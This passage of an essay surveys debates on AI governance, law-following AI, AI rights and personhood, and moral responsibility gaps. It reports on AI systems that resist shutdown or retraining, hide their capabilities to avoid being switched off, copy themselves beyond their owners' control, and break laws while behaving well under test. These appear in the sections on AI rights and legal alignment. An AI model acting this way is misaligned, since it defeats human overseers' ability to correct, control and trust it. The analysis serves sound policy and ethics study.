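Such measures need time to put in place, and they need people to remain in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there will probably be enough time and that people will probably remain in control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, despite their importance, because societies adopted them gradually and people decided how to use them.

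Their argument about time depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. After a laboratory develops a new method, companies must turn it into products, and then people must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not safely let them learn by crashing.

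If the effects of AI arrive at that pace, legislators can respond to them as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power to explain why people would stay in control. An AI system may be able to do something but lack the access to do it. A company can give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, monitor its actions and make them reversible. It can also install a circuit breaker that stops the agent automatically when something goes wrong. Stock markets adopted similar circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action,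 because they expect that person to start giving approval without checking.

They also reject the premise that AI will far surpass humans. They argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people. Chess is an exception, because a human partner only hinders the machine, but they expect few such exceptions in real work. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

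If the second prediction is right, the "super-persuader" that would undermine consent will never exist. This prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which an AI system talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. In a proper test, an AI system would try to talk volunteers into something seriously bad for them, which few universities would allow.

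Critics have disputed nearly every step of the essay's argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not be continuous with earlier technologies. That is a fair logical point, but a legislature mainly needs time to respond, and gradual effects would provide it whatever kind of technology AI is.

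The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Laboratories have moved quickly, as Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. But mathematics is more like chess than driving, because a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt hurts nobody. Epoch's finding that leading models still fall short at ordinary office work fits the essay better. Adoption may be speeding up, even in a profession as cautious as law. Thompson cites a survey of lawyers in 27 countries in which 40% worked in offices that used AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an office can use AI without relying on it.

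In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's dangers were abnormal and justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. They propose building resilience through measures such as paying experts to find security flaws, defending hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting AI models, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

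They also admit that the US government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has done little of this work. This matters for the continuity view because existing principles, even if adequate on paper, don't help someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted attack if officials could have passed the necessary law but didn't.

Narayanan added a more basic qualification in a July speech to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. METR reported in November that models are rapidly getting better at AI research, the ability that would make self-improvement possible, but its report does not establish that self-improvement has begun. The original essay did not look beyond its own scenario, on the grounds that people at the start of the Industrial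 Revolution could not usefully have planned for computers. It also left out military AI. The most developed case for relying on existing tools therefore does not cover the situation that most worries Bostrom and Kolt, and its authors doubt that this situation can be coherently described.

### Law for the people behind the machine

In each of the historical cases, judges and legislators extended an old rule to new things that people were doing. Managers ran the railway companies, and pilots flew the planes over the Causbys' farm for a government that obeyed court orders. Judges and legislators have never extended the law to a nonhuman agent with no humans inside it, so their past success may be weak evidence that they could.

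Strict liability for harm caused by a tiger falls on the person who keeps it. Someone who cannot control a tiger can still decide not to own one, and the rule gives them a good reason not to. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its AI agent will do can still decide whether to release it, what access to give it and how much insurance to buy. Courts could apply strict liability even to an agent far more intelligent than its owner, because the rule does not depend on the owner understanding the agent.

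This reply is strong as long as every AI agent has an owner whom a court can reach and who can shut it down. It weakens when the possible harm exceeds anything the owner could pay, since a company with $10 million loses the same amount whether it causes $10 million or $10 billion of damage. It fails for an agent that has copied itself onto computers its owner does not control, because the owner's decisions no longer affect what it does. Chesterman, who thinks existing law is good enough for now, makes a similar concession about superintelligence. Licences, liability and sanctions work only if a state can compel obedience, and a superintelligence might predict and defeat any attempt to constrain it.

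## The case for giving AI systems legal duties or legal status of their own

An AI agent that earned enough money to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died. If it then harmed someone, there would be no owner to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that the law may sometimes need to treat the agent itself as the defendant.

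Supporters of the new-subjects view disagree about how much legal status AI systems should have. The most modest proposals would give AI agents only duties. Others would add a few rights, so that AI agents have something to gain from living peacefully with people. Still others would make some AI systems legal persons.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which would owe legal duties and whose actions would count in law as their own, whether or not they had any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of babies, who have rights but can hardly owe duties. Slavery is the troubling precedent for duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues firmly reject it as a model. They also concede that once AI agents matter a great deal to the economy, people may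 be strongly tempted to give them rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on AI agents because the agents can understand them. After a stabbing, people blame the attacker and not the knife. But O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder. Earlier scholars often assumed that engineers would have to translate each law into code. Current AI models can read a statute and work out what it requires with some reliability, so an agent could in principle follow laws passed after its release.

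A law-following agent would refuse unlawful orders and would not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. If a landlord tells his AI agent to forge an eviction order, the agent should refuse. If he says only that he wants the flat empty by Friday, the agent may offer the tenant money to leave early, but it may not cut off her heating.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so serves its owner. It lacks what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting a rule as a reason to act. A henchman may still obey most laws, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it would cut off the heating if the tenant seemed unlikely to complain. It would also make a better accomplice than a human, because it would not testify in return for a lighter sentence and its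 owner might be able to erase its memory. Some customers would want such an agent, so O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect the market to supply only law-following ones.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is behind in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human soldiers might refuse, out of conscience or fear of prison. Agents built only for loyalty would obey, and legal immunity might protect the president afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone could deploy it in such a role. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

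Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a broader field they call legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Much of this needs no new legislation. Developers could build an agent to obey the rules that would bind a human in its position, even if those rules do not legally bind the agent. For example, an agent that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims even though no court could convict it of fraud.

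Kolt and colleagues prefer law to the documents that AI companies now write to guide their models, mainly because democratic legislatures are publicly accountable and companies largely are not. Law is also more detailed, and it has procedures for settling conflicts between values. But they regard obedience to the law as a minimum, since an agent could obey every law and still be cruel.

### When the law is unclear

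Deciding what to do when lawyers disagree about the law is harder for an AI agent than refusing to forge a court order. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two methods for these harder cases. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a highly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which would keep humans in charge of what the law means.

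An agent that judges legality by predicting court rulings might correctly predict that its owner would win because the judge takes bribes, or because nobody would find the evidence. These facts affect the verdict but do not make the conduct legal, so the agent would have to ignore them. American federal judges already do something similar when they apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. They estimate how the state's highest court would rule, and they would not count a judge's corruption as a reason. The method works less well for agents that work for the government, because many of the rules that bind officials are unlikely to come before a court.

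An AI agent could also ask for guidance when the law is unclear. Kolt and colleagues point out that under the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, an employee must sometimes seek clarification before acting. The landlord's agent could ask him or a lawyer whether an ambiguous clause in the lease lets it enter the flat. But an agent that called a lawyer about every legal question would be slow and expensive.

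Some scholars worry about AI agents that obey the law too strictly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may not have expected anyone to enforce a rule every time. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. The wording of New York's rule about keeping a hand on the wheel forbids self-driving cars, but an interpretation based on its purpose might allow safe ones. Human judges disagree about such questions, which limits the damage any one judge can do. If millions of agents shared one method of interpretation, a mistake in it would affect all of them at once.

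A similar danger arises if a single judge can change how every law-following agent in the country behaves. *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

All this assumes that engineers can build an agent that reliably follows the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that the proposal treats AI systems too much like ordinary software. Engineers can program a cash machine never to pay out more than the balance, but they cannot write "never commit fraud" into a system trained by deep learning and be sure that it will comply. Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems have engaged in insider trading in tests, and some can recognise when researchers are testing them. An agent might therefore obey the law in every test and break it later.

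### Rights that make peace worth keeping

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider the possibility that engineers will fail to align AI systems with human goals. They focus on systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically, and are at least moderately powerful. They argue that imposing duties on such a system would do little good, because the threat of punishment deters only those with something to lose.

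Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, it is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the developer has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. The developer can foresee this resistance and so has a reason to act first, which the system can also foresee.

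Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. For the humans, attacking means trying to permanently disempower or destroy the AI system. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and higher is better.

| What happens | Present law: humans, AI | With trade: humans, AI |
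|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3, 3 | 7, 7 |
| Only the humans attack | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Only the AI attacks | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under present law, an AI system that expects the humans not to attack gets a payoff of 5 if it attacks and 3 if it doesn't. If it expects them to attack, it gets 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

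Salib and Goldstein think that giving the AI system a right not to be switched off arbitrarily would often fail to prevent this, because such a right benefits the AI system only at the humans' expense. In the table, each side would need at least 5 points to give up the chance of a successful surprise attack, so peace would have to yield at least 10 in total. Under present law it yields only 6, however they divide it. The promise of such a right would also not be credible, since humans might break it as AI systems became more capable.

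Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, so that both sides could gain from trade. People might provide computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer, with each side receiving something it valued more than what it gave up. If years of such exchanges added 4 points to each side's share, peace would be worth 7 to each side and a surprise attack still only 5. A court could enforce each of the billions of small contracts involved, and a war would end them all. A single contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a serious breach there would be nobody left to sue.

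Trade does not guarantee peace. An AI system that is sure the humans will attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, it should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds.

The proposed rights resemble a corporation's more than a citizen's. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights, so the proposal avoids the problem of an AI agent copying itself to win an election. They also think that rights would make duties enforceable, because a court could fine an AI system for fraud if it had its own money.

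### What the bargain depends on

Trade requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour of an AI agent's time is worth $10,000 if it designs drugs and $50 if it checks invoices, while a person's hour of checking invoices is worth $20. The agent is faster with invoices too, but it would lose $9,950 for every hour it spent on them. It does better to keep designing drugs and pay a person for the two and a half hours needed to do the same checking.

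The argument from comparative advantage works only while the agent's time is scarce. If another copy of the agent could check invoices all day for a few cents' worth of electricity, nobody would pay a person $20 an hour to do it. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein claim only that worthwhile trade may last much longer than many people expect.

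The gains must also arrive before the balance of power changes. In the table, trade has to be worth more than 2 points to each side for peace to beat a successful surprise attack. If a year of trade is worth a quarter of a point, an AI system has to expect more than eight years of it. If the system expects to become strong enough within three years to seize everything without a fight, it has good reason to trade until then and attack afterwards, perhaps with resources it bought in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights make any difference, their expected effect is still beneficial. Their argument is most convincing for the moderately powerful systems they describe, and weaker for a superintelligence that has little to fear from a war.

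Each side must also know roughly how strong the other is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens if an AI system can hide its abilities. Suppose one in ten highly capable systems has bad goals, and each system brings people a benefit of 10 if its goals are good and a loss of 100 if they are bad. The average result is a loss of 1, so people would shut down any system they knew to be highly capable. Every highly capable system, including those with good goals, then gains by seeming weak, as long as hiding has little downside and usually works. Giving these systems secure rights might remove their reason to hide, but people would then have to tolerate systems that, on average, harmed them.

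*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a game in which each side moves once is too simple a model of relations between humans and AI, because fairness and reciprocity also affect what players do. This is a fair criticism of the table, but less fair of the proposal, which depends on repeated trade. The paper also observes that AI systems currently have no recourse against humans who cheat them. A right to sue would provide it if judges treated their claims fairly.

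Other writers want stronger rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. Some experts fear that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others and require fair procedures when the state restricts those rights. For example, the police may arrest a suspect before trial despite the suspect's right to liberty. In the same way, officials could switch off a dangerous AI system and hold a hearing afterwards. If the system won, they could switch it on again, so wrongly switching it off would be less serious than wrongly killing a person. But an AI system that expected officials to declare emergencies often would again have a reason to attack first.

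### What a legal person is for

Chesterman distinguishes two grounds for making something a legal person. The instrumental ground is that doing so is useful, as when a state lets a company own a factory. The inherent ground is that the being deserves recognition for its own sake, as when slavery was ended and rights were extended to married women, both after long political struggles.

Chesterman thinks neither ground is sufficient for AI at present. Stronger rules on liability can fill the practical gaps, and AI systems show no evidence of consciousness. They can imitate human conversation, but so can parrots, and that ability does not justify legal standing. Courts have been cautious even about clearly intelligent animals. When campaigners sued on behalf of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the judges refused to treat the animals as persons because they could not bear duties. Critics replied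 that infants are legal persons even though they cannot bear duties either.

Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could recognize AI systems as legal persons, but that none is required to and all should refrain for now. Chesterman would be willing to reconsider if an AI system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

For superintelligence, Chesterman sets out four options:

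1. States could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions.
2. They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.
3. They could let AI systems act for people in limited fields, such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name, so that liability always led back to a human.
4. They could agree on an international charter, so that no country destabilised the law elsewhere by recognising or rejecting AI persons on its own.

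A ban on self-replicating machines would deal with the most dangerous cases, but developers could move abroad or work in secret. Letting AI systems act only for others would suit ordinary business. It would not help with the agent that outlived its owner, because a court would have no human to trace liability to.

Leibo and colleagues think it is a distraction to argue about what an AI system really is. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can assign separately. A legislature could let courts punish an AI agent without giving it a vote, or allow it to make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

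Their best example comes from the law of the sea. A ship can do serious damage while its owner hides in another country behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a court to arrest the ship itself and treat it as the defendant, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. If nobody defends the ship and pays the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. In the same way, a court might seize an ownerless AI agent's money or order its software "arrested". But an agent with copies in several countries would be much harder to seize than a ship in harbour.

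Personhood can also consist mainly of duties that people owe to the entity granted it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that spends decades talking to an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel they owe the system care. A law protecting that system would need a different bundle of rights and duties from a law making a trading agent pay its debts.

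### Who pays if the AI system has no money?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised the most practical objection in 2017. As Chesterman explains it, if a self-driving car were a legal person and injured a pedestrian, the manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car. A car that owned nothing could not pay, so the victim would be worse off than under present law.

One reply is to make sure that an AI with legal personhood has money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two models from the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. In one, every AI agent has a legally responsible human. In the other, the agent is itself a legal person, with assets that a court can use to pay its victims. The second model works only if the assets are large enough. If a company made its delivery robot a legal person and gave it $100,000, the company would risk only that amount, however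 many people the robot hurt.

A better reply is that lawmakers can keep the manufacturer liable. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and owners to remain responsible for ensuring that their agents obey the law, even though the agents have duties of their own. The victim could then sue the manufacturer as well as the car. The objection is therefore very strong when an AI person replaces a human defendant, but much weaker when it is an additional defendant. It hardly applies when an agent no longer has an owner who could escape liability.

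### What counts as one AI system?

Before suing an AI system, a victim has to identify it. Kolt cites *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, on this problem. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model at once, and one of them cheats a pensioner out of his savings. If he sues that copy, it may have finished its task and shut down before the trial. If he sues the model, a court that ordered its deletion would also delete the 9,999 uninvolved copies. An agent facing a large fine might also create a new copy and transfer its money there, leaving the original with nothing.

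To help make AI systems accountable, Leibo and colleagues would attach legal status to long-running agents that have their own memories, rather than to the underlying models. Each agent would need a stable "address", such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity, so that people could find it and hold it to its obligations. Registration solved much the same problem for companies, which also have no bodies.

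As Hadfield and Koh observe, no such system yet exists for AI agents. If states built one, an agent could still run unregistered copies to avoid its debts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any AI agent without proof that it followed the law. If banks and suppliers did the same, an unregistered agent would find it hard to do business honestly, although it could still steal.

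### What legislatures have done

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. In 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and said it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

At least two US states have banned legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and many other things, including plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. These states have in effect adopted the first of Chesterman's options. Chesterman expects that if one country created AI persons, other countries would probably recognise them, which may make a ban in one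 place hard to maintain.

The bans would probably block Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since an AI system that is not a legal person could hardly own property or sue in its own name. They would not necessarily block legal duties for AI systems, because O'Keefe and colleagues' definition of a legal actor does not require personhood. California and New York have taken a small step toward such duties. Kolt and colleagues point out that both states' laws on advanced AI refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. But the laws place the duties on the companies that develop the models.

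## Who is morally responsible for what no one could predict or control

A legislature can make a company pay for harm regardless of what its staff knew. Moral blame is harder to assign because it depends on what a particular person controlled and could have known.

Ruth has a rare liver disease. Her hospital uses an AI system to plan treatments, and for three years patients treated on its plans have done clearly better than patients whose treatments were chosen by specialists. For Ruth it proposes two approved drugs, in doses and at intervals that differ from every known treatment. Her doctor, Elena Marsh, checks the plan and finds no obvious mistake, but she cannot follow the reasoning. She tells Ruth that nobody has tried this before, and Ruth agrees. The drugs react in a way that no one has recorded, and Ruth permanently loses her hearing. The developer had tested the system carefully,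 and the hospital had followed every rule.

### How a learning machine opens a gap

The best-known argument that nobody is to blame for such a harm is one that the philosopher Andreas Matthias set out in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. In outline, it runs:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it will do after it has learned from its surroundings.
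3. The machine's user cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. An operating manual describes what a device will do, and so passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

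No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will approach the best possible performance in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its designers have to accept some errors, so the wait isn't a defect in the usual sense.

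Matthias argues that programmers lose control by degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any mistake, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from the outside, because the network contains no list of what it has learned. If the program is an agent that works out of its maker's sight, the maker may not hear about a fault until much later.

Matthias also describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms, each of which frightens a healthy person. Clinics would use the system precisely because they have no expert, so they couldn't have one check every diagnosis. Ruth's hospital does have an expert, Marsh, who nevertheless knows less than the system about the only question that matters.

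In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that makers at least know how often their machines fail. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, Matthias argues, this guarantees nothing about any one lift and so can't help settle who is responsible. That seems too quick. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills three patients in a hundred has no guarantee about the next patient, but people still expect her to weigh the risk and would blame her for operating on a whim. Several of the replies to Matthias rely on this kind of knowledge.

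### Killer robots and the wish to punish

Matthias says little to support the claim that the machine itself is not to blame, but Sparrow (2007) defends it at length in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

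Sparrow considers who might be responsible. The programmers could not predict the aircraft's choice, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent it knew that it might go wrong, just as artillery officers know that shells may land off target. But Sparrow finds it peculiar to treat a weapon designed to choose its own targets like a stray shell.

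The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. One could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the aircraft suffered in a way that would give people remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He does not think intelligence is enough, so a machine with tactical expertise far beyond any human's could still fail this test.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because respect for the enemy requires at least that someone be answerable for every killing in war.

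Medicine has no such principle. Doctors have always prescribed drugs with rare side effects that nobody could foresee. Ruth also consented, unlike the soldiers. As it stands, her case looks more like terrible luck than a crime for which no one can be held responsible.

A small change makes the case much more like Sparrow's. Suppose investigators find that the system predicted the standard drugs would work just as well for Ruth, and that it chose the new ones to learn something useful for later patients. A doctor who did that would have betrayed her. Blame now seems clearly called for, yet Marsh, the hospital and the developer are as innocent as before. If responsibility gaps exist, this is a better example of one than most in Matthias's paper.

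In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher separates the question of who should pay for harm from that of who should be punished for it. Insurance or strict liability can cover compensation, but people who have been harmed also look for someone to blame. Danaher cites evidence that all human societies punish, that people in experiments will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they tend to base the punishment on what the offender deserves, even when they say they care about deterrence. If neither the robot nor its makers deserve punishment, the desire to punish has no appropriate target.

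Danaher's claim is partly about people's desire to punish. Someone who believes in just deserts could reply that justice has not failed, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet desire is still dangerous. The public may find a scapegoat, and Marsh, who signed the prescription, would be a convenient one. People may also lose trust in courts that never find anyone guilty. Danaher adds that the gap would be an opportunity for reformers who want the purpose of punishment to be reducing harm.

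One way to satisfy the desire would be to hold a company's senior managers responsible in the way that military commanders are held responsible for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but the precedent is discouraging. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

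### Blaming the decision to use it

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car when it crashes, but she may have chosen to drive after a night without sleep. When an AI system causes harm, one can likewise ask who decided to use it. Ruth's hospital could not have foreseen that she would lose her hearing, but it did know that an unpredictable system would sooner or later harm somebody.

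This reply works well when somebody was careless. If the hospital had bought the system because of a sales brochure, or Marsh had approved the plan without reading it, it would be clear whom to blame. But the hospital had three years of good results, and given what anyone knew, using the system was the right decision. Danaher similarly argues that it would be unfair to call manufacturers reckless merely for building an autonomous machine if they couldn't reasonably have expected its behaviour. People don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way.

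In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) looks for a basis of responsibility that doesn't depend on carelessness. In his thought experiment, a person presses a button to start a fully automated car factory. A part turns out to be missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. Calderonio argues that the robots didn't decide anything, since they only ran a program that a human had started. This identifies a human cause, but the person who pressed the button neither foresaw nor controlled the new design, and Calderonio allows that it may be too much to hold them entirely responsible.

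Matthias has since focused more on who holds power over the technology. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This helps when a company released a system too early because it expected no consequences, but not in Ruth's case, where the company was careful.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Perhaps someone can volunteer to take responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. The medical director of Ruth's hospital might sign a promise to do this for the hospital's AI system before it treats its first patient.

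Agreeing to take the blame probably doesn't make anyone deserve it. An innocent woman who confesses to a murder to protect her son doesn't become a murderer. But a promise can create duties. The director could be bound to investigate, apologise, pay for Ruth's care and resign if the system turned out to be unsafe.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that such duties exist even if nobody promised anything. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them appallingly. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer, which means explaining what he did and why, assuring them that he took care, and perhaps apologising.

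On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Marsh, the hospital's managers and the system's engineers all meet both conditions. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Each person's responsibility also doesn't shrink when more people are involved. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same time, neither can claim to be only half responsible for the death.

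Kiener says that this argument is not conclusive, and a defender of Matthias could object that it avoids the original question of who deserves blame. Kiener's answer to that may still be "nobody". But an honest explanation is a large part of what many victims want. The view is least satisfying in the version of the case where the system experimented on Ruth. Marsh can explain why she trusted the system, but neither she nor anyone else can justify what it did. Abundance also has a practical drawback, because a patient with a dozen people to ask may find that each refers her to another.

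### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice with several parts that can be extended to new kinds of entity. In an interview with Danaher for Philosophical Disquisitions, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, he distinguishes between attributing an act to someone, asking them to answer for it, and holding them to account.

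People already do some of this with those they don't consider full moral agents. Parents scold a two-year-old who bites, mainly so that she stops biting. Ruth's hospital could likewise attribute the choice of drugs to the system, question it about its reasons, and withdraw it until the developer had retrained it. This may seem sufficient to people who think blame is meant to improve future behaviour, but those who think it is about what a wrongdoer deserves will say that retraining a model is no more blame than repairing a lift is. Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that disputes about the gap largely repeat older ones about what responsibility is, and that seems right here.

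Peter Königs (2022) asked what harm a responsibility gap would do if one existed. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) class him as a deflationist, someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. Ruth's case gives this view a good deal of support. An insurance fund could pay her, regulators could make developers careful by threatening to withdraw their licences, and investigators could find out how the drugs reacted and warn other hospitals. The only thing missing would be a person to blame, and people already manage without one after natural disasters such as earthquakes.

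Matthias's own paper describes such a case, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. His reason for treating learning machines differently is that their use is growing. This growth matters because a society can treat a few accidents a year as nobody's fault, but if most serious harms were nobody's fault, people might stop expecting anyone to answer for anything.

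In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A surgeon with one donor liver and two dying patients has no good option, and may suffer for years over the choice. Letting a machine choose could spare her that suffering. But it could also let officials who failed to fund more transplants escape responsibility.

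These replies mostly concern blame, and blame may not be the only thing that goes missing. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps, all of which could arise in Ruth's hospital:

- A culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. Ruth asks why she was given those drugs, and Marsh can only say that the system recommended them.
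- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. If the health service requires its hospitals to use the system, voters may be unable to find out how it decides.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the future. The engineers assume that doctors will check for drug interactions, the doctors assume that the engineers have done so, and nobody checks.

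The gaps need different remedies. Better training and clearer job descriptions could close the active responsibility gap without making anyone culpable for Ruth's injury. An insurance fund would not narrow the moral accountability gap. On Kiener's view, Marsh owes Ruth an explanation, but she may not have a good one.

### What superhuman ability adds

A machine far less intelligent than a human can raise this problem, as Matthias's lift does. Matthias also notes that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. A system that reasons better than any doctor would create further difficulties.

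Surgeons may be unable to judge the decisions of Ruth's system even afterwards. When a human surgeon harms a patient, other surgeons read the notes and decide whether the operation was a reasonable choice. If the system is better than all of them, they may never know whether it made a mistake or made the best choice available and the patient was harmed anyway. No program can check such a decision the way one can check a mathematical proof. Records of past patients help when there are hundreds of similar cases, but much less when only one person has ever received the treatment. Nobody could then establish that the decision was wrong, let alone who was to blame for it.

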